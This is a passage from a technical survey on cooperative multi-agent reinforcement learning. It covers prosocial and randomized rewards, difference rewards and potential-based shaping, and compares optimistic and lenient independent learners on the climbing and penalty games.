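Making action a dominant in this game would take much larger changes. The payoffs for (a, c) and (c, a) would have to rise from −100 to between 9 and 10, and those for (a, b) and (b, a) from 0 to more than 2. If −100 stood for two robots colliding, the agents would then be rewarded almost as much for a collision as for success. That does no harm while both play a, but it gives them no reason to avoid a collision if one of them fails.

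### The stag hunt and prosocial rewards

Designers can also change who receives a reward instead of inventing new payoffs. They can do this without knowing the best joint action. The standard test case is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. In the version below, the first number in each cell is hunter 1's reward.

| Hunter 1 (rows) / Hunter 2 (columns) | stag | hare |
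|---|---|---|
| **stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If p is the probability that the partner hunts stag, hunting stag is worth 4p and hunting hare is worth 3. An agent that receives only its own reward should therefore hunt stag only if p is above 75%. If each agent instead receives the sum of both rewards, stag is worth 8p + 3(1 − p) and hare is worth 3p + 6(1 − p), so p only has to exceed 37.5%. Hunting stag is then the better choice even with a partner that picks at random. Hare-hare is still an equilibrium, but the agents are less likely to reach it.

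Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, derived the threshold for any game of this type. An agent gives weight α to its partner's reward and 1 − α to its own. Let h be the reward for hunting stag together, g for hunting it alone, c for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, and m for hare when both choose it. The agent prefers stag if p is above

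p* = [(m − g) − α(c − g)] / (h + m − g − c).

In the example, the threshold is 75% at α = 0 and 37.5% at α = 0.5. Equal weights halve the threshold whenever hunting hare gives the same reward regardless of what the partner does. The threshold is then always below 50%, however low the reward for hunting stag alone.

Peysakhovich and Lerer focused mainly on designers who control only one of the agents. They trained pairs with a policy gradient method, which shifts an agent's action probabilities towards whatever raises its reward. Joint hunting paid 2 and the safe option paid 1, and they varied the penalty for hunting alone. One prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, because once it hunted reliably, its selfish partner earned more by joining in.

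Results were mixed in larger groups. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, making the central one prosocial greatly raised the chance of a good outcome, but making one agent prosocial had little effect when all five were connected to each other. In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and the lowest effort determines what all of them gain. Coordination in this game stayed poor even when all five were prosocial. All players already receive the same gain, so sharing rewards only spreads the penalty for effort.

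The last set of tests used games with many steps, including three on a 5×5 grid. In one, two agents earned 5 points each for catching a stag together and 1 for each plant, and lost points for meeting the stag alone. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but in this game a single prosocial agent made little difference. The stag chased the nearest agent. That agent usually lost points before its partner arrived, so it learned to keep away from the stag. When the stag fled instead, the agents never learned to hunt it, even with fairly large penalties for meeting it alone, because they hardly ever reached it together by chance.

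Some later learners cooperate without any change to the rewards. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, a 2026 paper, tested several algorithms on a 9×9 stag hunt, and all settled on stag except those set to be highly risk-averse. However, a lone stag hunter lost nothing in that game, so it is milder than the versions with heavy penalties.

### Randomized rewards

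In *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to use altered rewards without knowing which alteration is needed. Their method creates many versions of the game with randomly altered rewards and trains a separate team on each. It then tests all the teams on the original rewards and trains the best one further on the original rewards.

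They first proved how badly ordinary policy gradient can do in the stag hunt. Each agent starts with a random probability of hunting stag, and the pair can reach stag-stag only if at least one agent starts above the threshold. For the 75% threshold in the example above, the chance of success is therefore at most 1 − 0.75², or 44%. It is at most 2% when the payoffs are 4 for hunting stag together, 3 for hunting hare while the partner hunts stag, 1 when both hunt hare, and −100 for hunting stag alone.

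If the designer instead draws all four payoffs at random between −1 and 1 for each of N training runs, the chance that at least one run finds stag-stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. With ten runs, this chance is more than 99%, however severe the original penalty. This guarantee covers only the two-action stag hunt.

In Monster-Hunt, a grid game modelled on one by Peysakhovich and Lerer, agents earn 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for an apple, and lose 2 for meeting the monster alone. Tang and colleagues varied these three numbers between −5 and 5. Their method consistently beat six alternatives, including a shared reward and several exploration techniques. One useful change made apples worthless and gave 2 for meeting the monster alone. With these rewards, the agents sometimes learned to meet and then hunt together, and sometimes learned to wait in a corner for the monster. Further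 training on the original rewards led to the better strategy every time, but there were only three runs, each with a different random seed.

The most complex test was a two-player version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. In the setting without a penalty for losing mass, the full method scored 8.9, compared with 3.3 for the best of an equal number of ordinary training runs. Sharing the reward fully did not work as well, because both agents then gained when one ate the other, and the smaller agent learned to wait in a corner to be eaten. The best altered rewards, which few designers would have guessed, removed the bonus for eating the partner and left each agent with its own reward. Agents trained with them scored 6.0 before the final training.

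### How much to share

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured how much reward agents must give away before selfish behaviour disappears. In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Each agent does best when the others hold back while it picks, so the game is not cooperative even in Fulda and Ventura's wider sense. Each agent kept a share s of its reward and divided the rest equally among the others.

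The group's total was 295 at s = 0.33 and 540 at s = 0.29. In Clean Up, where agents must clean a river before apples will grow, the best result came at s = 0.25. New agents that Willis and colleagues trained at these levels did better than agents with a full team reward, which corresponds to s = 0.14. This is probably because agents cannot tell from a single team reward whose action earned it. Du, Leibo and colleagues describe this difficulty in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2023). One response is to compute a separate reward for each agent.

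In a third game, Externality Mushrooms, sharing rewards slightly lowered the total reward. Even without sharing, a selfish agent did best in the long run by eating mushrooms that benefit everyone. Agents trained in the full group from the start did not learn this strategy, but agents did learn it when the researchers added players one at a time.

Designers can now also leave the choice of rewards to a language model. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (Urgun and Gungor, 2026) uses the cooking game Overcooked, where two chefs on either side of a counter must pass ingredients across it. The chefs learned nothing when they were rewarded only for delivering soups. The game's built-in bonuses went to whichever chef acted, and rewarded picking up any cooked soup, even one nobody had ordered. With these bonuses, the chefs delivered 407 soups in 150 test episodes, all of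 them wrong. Splitting the same bonuses equally between the chefs raised the average score from 0.4 to 65.6.

A language model that rewrote the rewards using a diagnostic tool reached 87.2. With five training runs per design, the gain over the equal split could still be due to chance. Urgun and Gungor also had to build the diagnostics separately for each task, and those for Overcooked already encoded which soups were worth cooking.

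## Can each agent be given its own reward that serves the whole team?

The two Overcooked chefs failed when each bonus went only to the chef who acted. A fully shared reward avoids this problem, but in a large team it makes each agent's effect hard to see. In the late 1990s, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer of NASA's Ames Research Center looked for individual rewards that avoid both problems, calling their programme "collective intelligence". *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) covers large groups of learning agents with little or no central control, such as the routers of a data network. The designer scores the whole group's behaviour with one function G, the world utility. Wolpert and Tumer ask which reward each agent should get so that agents pursuing their own rewards also achieve a high G.

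### Two requirements

The first requirement is that an agent's gain must be the team's gain. A system is factored if, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its own reward gᵢ rises exactly when G rises. For any two joint actions z and z′ that differ only in agent i's part,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

When agent i improves its own reward, other agents' rewards may fall, as long as G does not. Requiring only that G rises whenever every agent's reward rises would not be enough. Road traffic meets that condition if G is the sum of the drivers' rewards, since speeding up every driver raises the sum. But drivers choose separately, and they can end up in a jam if each takes the route that is fastest for itself.

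The second requirement is learnability, which measures how strongly an agent's reward responds to its own action compared with other agents' actions. A shared reward is factored by definition, but its learnability is poor in a large team. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this kind of reward to stock options. Employees who hold them gain when the company gains, but in a large company they can hardly see how their own work affects the share price.

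The two requirements can conflict. Suppose agent 1 picks a number x, agent 2 picks a number y, and G is x times y. A reward for agent 1 that depends only on x would be perfectly learnable. But raising x helps the team if y is positive and hurts it if y is negative, so no such reward is factored for both positive and negative y. Wolpert and Tumer therefore require the system to be factored and look for the most learnable reward that meets this requirement.

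### The difference reward

A designer can subtract from G any quantity that agent i cannot influence. Agent i's reward is then G(z) − h(z₋ᵢ), where z₋ᵢ denotes the other agents' actions and h can be any function. If only agent i changes its action, the value of h stays the same, so the agent's reward changes by exactly as much as G does. The system is therefore factored for every h, and the designer can choose the h that removes the most noise.

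A natural choice is the result the team would have had if agent i had taken some fixed default action cᵢ:

Dᵢ(z) = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

This is the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him.

Suppose 101 agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and G is the sum of their choices. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises G by 1, but the other 100 choices add up to 50 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × ¼) = 5. Under the shared reward, the agent would have to try each action about 200 times to estimate the difference between them with a standard error of 0.5, half the size of the effect. With 10,001 agents, it would need 100 times as many trials. Under the difference reward with a default of 0, the other agents' choices cancel and the agent receives the number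 it chose, so one trial of each action is enough.

The default can be something other than "do nothing". In theory, the best term to subtract is approximately the average of G over the agent's possible actions, weighted by how likely it is to take each one. Wolpert and Tumer called the resulting reward the aristocrat utility. It is awkward to use because those probabilities change as the agent learns from the reward, which puts the reward out of date. A simpler option is a fixed default close to the agent's average action, even if no agent could take that action. In Wolpert and Tumer's experience, this nearly always gave a higher G than a default of doing nothing.

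### The bar problem

Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, tested the idea on a version of a well-known puzzle about a crowded bar. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to go out. A night with x visitors adds x·e^(−x/6) to the week's total. This amount is highest at six visitors and close to zero on a packed night. Since there are four times as many agents as the bar can comfortably hold in a week, the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a total of about 13.2.

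The experiment compared three rewards, using simple independent learners much like those of Claus and Boutilier. When each night's visitors split that night's reward equally, the agents spread out evenly, with about 24 on every night, and the average total was 3.25. An agent on the packed night earned almost nothing, so it always gained by joining a quieter night, even one that was already full. After 2,000 weeks, the total was 6.01 with the shared reward and 13.05 with the difference reward, with which the agents found the best arrangement. A seventh visitor to a quiet night lowers that night's contribution from 2.21 to 2.18, so that agent's difference reward is slightly negative and it does better on the packed night.

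Over 50 runs, agents with the shared reward also reached the optimum eventually, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents with the difference reward. In a variant where only one night counted, agents with the shared reward took five times as long. The shared reward worked well when there were few agents. The difference reward also requires less information, because an agent only has to know the attendance on its own night.

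### Getting the comparison right

The argument for the difference reward assumes that agent i cannot influence the term the designer subtracts. Wolpert and Tumer built a test in which this assumption fails. Each leader has two followers who always go out on the same night as the leader. In a simplified version with two nights, the team earns 1 if all three go on night 1 and 0 if all go on night 0. The reward formula also gives a value, say 2, for the impossible case in which the leader goes on night 0 and the followers on night 1.

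Suppose the designer replaces only the leader's action with the default, night 0. The leader then receives 1 − 2 = −1 for choosing night 1 and 0 − 0 = 0 for choosing night 0, so it learns the wrong choice. This happens because the subtracted term depends on where the followers went, which the leader decided. If the designer resets all three agents to the default, the leader receives 1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it learns to choose night 1.

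In the full experiment, Wolpert and Tumer began with random guesses about who influenced whom, and the team did badly. After 500 weeks, a program found, for each agent, the two others whose choices had correlated most closely with its own, and added them to the set being reset for that agent. Performance then jumped to the optimum. Tasks with many steps raise the same difficulty, because one agent's move can change what its partners do later.

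Chance events can also obscure an agent's contribution. In *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, Moghaddasi (2026) trained eight firefighting agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) in a simulator where fire spreads at random over a 64 × 64 map. The simulator saves the state of its random number generator, so it can replay a step with the same random draws but without one agent's water or fireline. The difference in burning is that agent's reward. In a test on 32 saved moments, using separate random draws for the two replays made the variance of this reward 934 times as large. It also made the reward negative in 47% of samples, although firefighting never increases burning in this simulator.

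With the same learning algorithm and eight training runs per reward, the average burn score (lower is better) was 26.6% under the shared reward and 20.9% under the difference reward. A simpler local reward, which counted the cells an agent treated at or next to the fire, including those a teammate had already covered, gave 24.7%. The difference reward had a lower burn score than each alternative in all eight paired comparisons. When Moghaddasi made ground crews carry their own water and let them start firelines from burned ground, the gap widened, with the difference reward at 11.3% and the shared reward at 21.2%.

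These results depend on a simulator that can return to any moment and run an extra replay for each agent. When a neural network estimated each agent's contribution instead, the burn score was 27.0%, no better than under the shared reward.

Researchers have also begun to apply the idea to teams of language models, where removing an agent can be as simple as not showing its text to the others. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained pairs in which a "thinker" writes out reasoning and a "solver" gives the final answer. The thinker's reward is based on the pair's score minus the solver's score when it works alone. On 500 mathematics problems, four models each solved 5 to 11 more problems (1.0 to 2.2 percentage points) with this method than with a shared reward. Other results were mixed. One of the four models fell from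 57.5% to 45% on a smaller test, and with a different training algorithm another model fell from 87.0% to 84.4% on the 500 problems. The method also used more computation than the shared reward. The solver's reward can't be calculated in the same way, because without the solver there is no answer to score.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams in which a planner directs several workers, combining a reward for the team's accuracy with credit based on Shapley values. An agent's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to each of the smaller groups it could have joined. A reward based on Shapley values is not factored in general, because an agent can raise its average by helping hypothetical groups even if the actual team does worse.

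### The climbing game again

None of this solves the climbing game. If c is the default action, agent 1's difference reward is the payoff in each cell minus the payoff for c in the same column.

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 11 | −30 | −5 | −8 |
| **b** | −30 | 7 | 1 | −7.33 |
| **c** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the shared reward, the averages against a random partner were −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67 for a, b and c. All three have fallen by 1.67, so c still has the highest average by the same margin. Any other default would also shift all three equally. Agent 1 still needs a partner that plays a about 61% of the time before a becomes its best choice, and (b, b) is still an equilibrium. A factored reward preserves every best reply, including those that keep a team in a poor equilibrium.

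The noise in agent 1's reward for a hardly falls either, from a standard deviation of 17.3 to 16.9. In the example with 101 agents, each choice added a fixed amount to the total, so subtraction could separate one agent's part from the rest. But in the climbing game, the effect of playing a depends on what the partner does.

Difference rewards can become uninformative when agents depend closely on each other. If it takes two robots to lift a box, a robot that arrives alone adds nothing to the team's score, so it gets no more reward than if it had stayed away. Moghaddasi describes D++, a 2016 method that measures how the team's score would change if imagined copies of the agent were added. The lone robot then gets credit for being where a partner would be useful. This can draw agents towards joint actions they have never completed, but it rewards them for results that did not happen, so an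 agent can increase its own reward without helping the team.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add bonuses for intermediate steps because the real reward comes too rarely to learn from, but these bonuses can teach the wrong behaviour. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) describes a famous case in which Randløv and Alstrøm gave a learner extra rewards to help it ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles instead. For example, if a rider earns 1 point for every ten metres it moves towards the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect points for ever by riding in a loop.

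Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus in 1999 that rules this out. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. If the rider's potential rises by 1 for every ten metres closer to the goal, it loses on the way back what it gained on the way out (ignoring discounting). More generally, if an agent passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the potentials in between cancel, and its discounted bonuses add up to

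γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change that amount, because it depends only on where it started. Every policy's total therefore shifts equally, and the best policy stays the same. Ng and his co-authors also proved that bonuses of any other form will change the best policy in some task.

Devlin and Kudenko extended the result to several agents in 2011. If the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a single-agent task, so potential-based bonuses do not change its best replies. An equilibrium consists of best replies, so the set of equilibria also stays the same. But the bonuses affect which states the agents visit early on, so they can lead the team to a better or worse equilibrium.

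The effect on the final result can also be small. Urgun and Gungor tested a hand-written bonus of this kind in a foraging game where two agents must pick up each item of food together. Rewarding each agent for getting closer to the nearest food nearly doubled the average score during training, but the final score was 0.664 with the bonus and 0.704 without it, a difference well within the variation between runs. The bonus drew each agent to its nearest food, even when this took the pair further from food that both could reach.

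In the climbing game, a potential on states doesn't favour any action, because there is only one state and the bonus is always (γ − 1)Φ(s), the same constant for a, b and c. To favour a, the designer would have to attach potentials to actions as well, and would need to know that a is the right action to favour.

### Combining the two methods

Devlin and colleagues combined difference rewards with potential-based shaping in two ways. The first keeps the shared reward and uses the team's result without agent i as agent i's potential. It needs no hand-written potential and keeps the guarantee that shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged. The second adds a hand-written potential to the difference reward. It loses the guarantee because difference rewards change the equilibria in some tasks. They cannot do this in a one-step game, but over several steps an agent's earlier moves can affect the term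 that the designer subtracts.

The first test resembled the bar problem. One hundred agents chose among five sections of a beach, each of which was best with seven visitors. Difference rewards with a hand-written potential led to the best result, and agents learned 23.8 times as fast as with difference rewards alone. However, the potential assigned every agent to a section using the best arrangement, with 72 agents in the middle and seven in each of the others. The speed-up therefore shows how much shaping can help when the designer already knows the answer. A potential that encouraged agents to go to slightly overcrowded sections lowered the final result.

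The automatic method beat the plain shared reward but did worse than the shared reward with the detailed hand-written potential. When the agents had five moves instead of one, the automatic method still helped and did better than the hand-written potential, which lost much of its benefit.

In the second test, four agents started near the centre of a grid and had to observe four points near the corners. The potential rewarded distance from the centre. On a 100 × 100 grid where 5% of moves failed, adding it to the difference reward improved the result by 196%. This potential contained much less information than the one for the beach, but moving outwards was clearly a good strategy. Without the potential, agents rewarded only for their own observations did better than agents with difference rewards, because the agents rarely got in each other's way and the difference reward had little to correct.

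### Rewards written by language models

Designing a good potential or bonus requires some knowledge of the task, and language models can now supply some of that knowledge. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that designers should describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language and let a model translate it into reward code. *CRAFT* (2025) trains several robots on a sequence of tasks. When a reward function fails, a language model receives it with advice on how to improve it, and writes a new one.

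Language models do not automatically divide credit well. In Overcooked, Urgun and Gungor found that a model that had the source code and trial runs but not their diagnostic tool wrote a reward that scored 37.3, well below the hand-written equal split. At one step in the search with the tool, penalties for wrong soups stopped the chefs from making them, but the chefs then delivered nothing. The model then added what had been missing, shared credit for putting useful ingredients in the pot, and the score rose from 0 to 110.7 in a single trial run.

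Urgun and Gungor then changed only who received this credit. In the selected reward, each placement gave 4.5 points to the cook and 1.5 to the chef who supplied the ingredients. When the cook received all 6, the team's score fell to 0.4, and useful placements dropped from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The supplier still received half the reward for every delivery, but deliveries were apparently too rare for it to learn that passing ingredients was worthwhile.

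*GARDEN* tested whether such a reward can work in more than one task. A language model developed one reward program on three kitchens and another on three combat scenarios. New teams then trained with these programs in scenarios the model had not seen. Replacing the games' default rewards with these programs raised scores by 58.2% and 52.5% in two new kitchens. In combat, it raised the win rate from 27.3% to 96.1% for ten marines against eleven, and from 74.6% to 83.6% in battles with random units.

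The kitchen gains are relative to default bonuses that stayed at full strength throughout training, whereas the standard settings gradually phase them out. Each reward program also came from a single search, so the ten training runs per scenario do not show how much the results would vary if the model repeated the search.

One of the model's revisions dealt with the conflict that Wolpert and Tumer described. An early combat reward penalised each unit for its own death, and the team won 22 of 256 battles. The model examined recordings of the fights, replaced the individual penalties with a shared reward for keeping units alive, and revised several other terms, after which the next team won 238 battles.

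Unlike a difference reward, a program of this kind comes with no proof that increasing an agent's reward also increases the team's. *GARDEN* instead tests candidates and keeps the one that leads to the best task results. For each family of tasks, the search could use up to 30 training runs of about five million steps each.

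## How do learners cope with rewards they cannot change, and how well?

A designer who cannot improve the rewards can still change what each agent does with them. Of the five table-based learners described here, only the joint-action learner sees its partner's actions. The other four differ from ordinary Q-learning mainly in treating bad rewards, to varying degrees, as the result of a partner's mistake. The idea is still in use. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists optimistic forms of Q-learning among the existing methods for agents that train separately.

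The update rules below are for games with one state. A learner that also works with several states replaces the reward r with r plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, as in ordinary Q-learning.

### Joint-action learning

A joint-action learner applies the Q-learning update to the pair of actions the team has just played:

Q(a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q(a₁, a₂) + αr

Noise does little harm to such a table. In the version of the climbing game where the reward for (b, b) is randomly 14 or 0, the table's entry for (b, b) settles around 7, well below the 11 for (a, a).

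The agent also needs a rule for picking its own action from this table. If it averages over the partner's past choices, the shadowing returns. Claus and Boutilier tried using the best entry in each row instead, which ranks agent 1's actions correctly at 11, 7 and 5. This rule did badly in the penalty game with k = −10, because a and c both have a best entry of 10 and the agent ignores which of them its partner prefers. Mixing the best entry and the average in equal parts led to an optimal equilibrium every time. The average breaks the tie because the agent values a more highly if its partner has played a more often than c.

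In the climbing game, however, weighting each action's best and average payoffs equally would not be enough. Against a random partner, agent 1 would value a at 2.33 and c at 3.33, so it would still prefer c. Agent 1 would prefer a only if the best payoff had a weight above 57%, and agent 2 only if it had a weight above 67%.

Fulda and Ventura's Incremental Policy Learning also uses a joint table but breaks ties by reinforcing whichever optimum the team happens to reach. The table's size is a problem for all such methods. On the simulated surface with 270 actuators, each with five actions, independent learners store 1,350 values for each position of the object. A full joint table would need 5²⁷⁰ entries per position, a number with 189 digits. According to Matignon and colleagues, at most 16 actuators act on the object at once, but a table for those 16 would still need about 153 billion entries.

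### Distributed Q-learning

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed an optimistic learner that needs no information about its partners' actions. It remembers only the best result each of its own actions has brought:

Qmax(a) ← max(Qmax(a), r)

The values start at the lowest possible reward and can only rise. In the climbing game, agent 1's values become 11, 7 and 5 for a, b and c, and agent 2's become 11, 7 and 6. Both agents choose a. If one of them later explores and they receive −30, their values do not change, so both still prefer a.

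To break ties, each agent stores its current choice separately and changes it only when another action has a strictly higher value. Suppose two agents in the penalty game first receive 10 by playing (c, c). Both receive the reward at the same moment, so both switch to c. If they later explore (a, a) and receive 10 again, the value of a only equals that of c, so neither agent switches. The agents thus adopt the first optimum they find as a convention, without communicating.

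The same memory misleads these agents when the reward for (b, b) is noisy. Once both have recorded a 14 for b, they prefer b to a, and further experience does not correct the error because the recorded value never falls.

### Hysteretic Q-learning

Matignon and colleagues introduced a compromise in 2007. A hysteretic learner takes bad rewards into account, but with a lower learning rate:

- if r ≥ Q(a): Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr
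- if r < Q(a): Q(a) ← (1 − β) Q(a) + βr, where β is smaller than α

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, good surprises move a value ten times as strongly as bad ones. Against a random partner, the value of a stops drifting when the pull of the 11 balances the pull of the −30 and the 0:

0.1 × (11 − Q) = 0.01 × (30 + Q) + 0.01 × Q

This gives Q = 6.67 for a. The same calculation gives 4.76 for b and 4.17 for c, so agent 1 prefers a. Agent 2 also prefers a, because its values for a, b and c settle near 6.67, 3.33 and 5.42.

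Adding noise to (b, b) raises agent 1's value for b against a random partner to about 6.1, still below the 6.67 for a. But if both agents happen to play b for a while, the 14s outweigh the 0s and the value of b climbs to about 12.7, more than the 11 that (a, a) pays. Bringing that value below 11 would require β to be more than 27% of α. Once β is more than about 14% of α, though, the −30s make agent 2 prefer c to a against a random partner. No single ratio avoids both mistakes in this game, so the result depends on which actions the agents settle on early.

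Hysteretic learners have no rule for choosing between equally good optima. They rely on exploration that fades over time, so that a small random advantage for one optimum can grow until both agents choose it.

### Lenient learning

Forgiving bad rewards makes the most sense early on, when partners are still choosing almost at random. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) therefore described an agent that ignores most bad rewards at first and fewer as it gains experience. They first published the idea in 2005. Wei and Luke later revised the method and extended it to games with several states, calling it LMRL2.

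An LMRL2 agent keeps a temperature T(a) for each action. It starts at 50 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent picks that action. If a reward is at least as high as Q(a), the agent makes the ordinary Q-learning update. If it is lower, the agent makes the update only with probability

1 − e^(−1/(θT(a))).

The setting θ controls how long the leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent learns from about 2% of bad rewards at the start, 39% after 640 uses of the action and 95% after 1,000. The temperatures also control exploration through the softmax rule. Once their average drops below 2, the agent stops exploring and always picks the action with the highest value. Wei and Luke found that this sudden stop often came just in time to keep a partner's exploration from spoiling a good solution.

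The hardest version of the climbing game makes every payoff random. Each cell below gives one of its two numbers with equal probability, and the averages are the same as in the original game.

| Agent 1 (rows) / Agent 2 (columns) | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| **b** | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
| **c** | 5 or −5 | 5 or −5 | 10 or 0 |

In one run that Panait and colleagues traced, both agents first valued action b at about 14. They kept choosing it, so its temperature fell and they began to count its rewards of 0 as well. As their estimates of b fell, they tried other actions again. They had used action a less often and were still lenient towards it, so its good results counted for more than its penalties, and both agents switched to it.

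LMRL2 has no special rule for ties either. While both agents are lenient, two equally good actions can look the same for a long time. Eventually one agent starts to favour one of them, which makes the other a bad choice for its partner. In one run of the penalty game with extreme leniency, the values of a and c stayed close to 10 for about 6,500 rounds. Then agent 1 suddenly settled on a, and agent 2 followed about 250 rounds later.

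### Recursive FMQ

A learner can also try to work out whether its best reward was typical or lucky. In *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002) presented FMQ ("frequency maximum Q-value"), a way of selecting actions that favours those that often bring their highest reward. They reported that agents using it almost always found the best joint action, even when miscoordination was heavily penalised. Matignon and colleagues developed it into recursive FMQ, which is less sensitive to a partner's exploration.

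The agent keeps the ordinary average Q(a), the best reward so far Qmax(a), and an estimate F(a) of how often the action brings that best reward. A new best reward resets F(a) to 1. After that, F(a) moves 1% of the way towards 1 whenever the agent receives the best reward again, and 1% of the way towards 0 whenever it receives less. The agent ranks its actions by

E(a) = F(a) Qmax(a) + (1 − F(a)) Q(a).

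The first time both agents play a together in the ordinary climbing game, they each receive 11 and reset F(a) to 1. Each now values a at 11, more than any other action could be worth, so both play it again in the next round. As long as they keep receiving 11, F(a) stays near 1.

If (b, b) gives a reward of 14 or 0, the first 14 draws both agents to b in the same way. But only half of the following rounds give 14, so F(b) falls towards 0.5 and Q(b) towards 7. The value of b therefore approaches 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 7 = 10.5, just below 11, and agents that have already found (a, a) can then return to it. Ties cause no problem because recursive FMQ uses distributed Q-learning's rule of changing an agent's choice only when another action is strictly better. Its main limitation is that it works only in games with one state.

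### Results on the climbing and penalty games

Matignon and colleagues compared the independent learners in 500 trials per game and counted how often the team ended up choosing a best joint action. They did not test lenient learners because these were difficult to tune.

| Game | Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, k = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
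| Penalty game, k = −100 | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing game | 16% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Climbing game, (b, b) noisy | not tested | 7% | 82% | 100% |
| Climbing game, all payoffs noisy | not tested | not tested | 0% | 58% |

Any of the three modified learners can solve the ordinary climbing game, but their performance differs when rewards are noisy. Recursive FMQ does best because it estimates how much of the variation is noise, but it still fails in 42% of trials when every payoff is random. A single reward of −65 is probably enough to disrupt its learning. If an agent's average for action a is 11, one such reward lowers it to 3.4, and the combined value E(a) drops from about 11.5 to 7.7.

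The percentages also depend on the learners' settings, which Matignon and colleagues chose largely by intuition and trial and error. Hysteretic learners, like plain Q-learners, needed a carefully chosen exploration schedule, while distributed Q-learning and recursive FMQ worked with a constant rate of exploration.

### More agents and more states

Matignon and colleagues also built a penalty game for up to five agents. If every agent plays a or c, the team earns 10 when at least half play a and loses 100 otherwise. The team can also get a mediocre result with b. With five agents and no noise, every learning method succeeded in at least 91% of trials. When the reward for the mediocre result was random, recursive FMQ succeeded in 94% of trials, compared with 56% for hysteretic learners, 10% for plain Q-learning and none for distributed Q-learning. Each trial took 80,000 rounds, eight times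 as many as with two agents.

Recursive FMQ cannot be used in games with several states. In one such game, agent 1 chooses between a safe route worth 7 and a risky one, on which the two agents must then pick matching actions or lose 100. Distributed and hysteretic learners found the better, risky route in all 200 trials, whereas plain Q-learners found it in 6%. When the safe route gave a reward of either 14 or 0 instead of 7, hysteretic learners succeeded in 39% of trials and distributed Q-learners in none.

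Ignoring penalties also hurt performance in a chase on a 10 × 10 grid. Two predators had to corner a randomly moving prey together, and both lost 50 if they collided or if one attacked without support. After 10,000 training trials, hysteretic learners made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps and distributed Q-learners about 25. In the last 1,000 test trials, the distributed learners received 6,109 penalties, compared with 3,333 for hysteretic learners and 2,325 for plain Q-learners. These are averages of only five runs, but the cause is clear enough: distributed Q-learners remember only their best results, so they do not learn that an action often ends in a collision.

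Having many agents was less of an obstacle by itself. On the surface with 270 actuators, the best possible policy moves the object to its goal in three steps when every action works as intended. Although they had learned something useful, plain Q-learners still needed about 20 steps after 300 trials. Distributed Q-learning failed there too, because the actuators sometimes acted at random.

### A wider comparison

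Wei and Luke ran a larger test of seven learning methods on 12 games, with 10,000 runs of each method on each game it could play. They tuned each method separately for each game. They also distinguished correct policies, which do the right thing in every state the team will reach, from complete policies, which do so in every state of the game.

The table shows the number of successful runs in four of the games. SOoN ("swing between optimistic or neutral") is a version of FMQ that Matignon and colleagues developed for games with several states.

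| Game | LMRL2 | Q-learning | Distributed | Hysteretic | FMQ | SOoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing game | 9,999 | 1,661 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,956 | 10,000 |
| Climbing game, (b, b) noisy | 9,930 | 1,820 | 2,821 | 7,454 | 9,857 | 9,995 |
| Climbing game, all payoffs noisy | 9,016 | 1,763 | 3,874 | 2,558 | 3,894 | 8,723 |
| Relative Overgeneralization 3 | 7,332 | 5,337 | 2,272 | 2,737 | not applicable | 5,171 |

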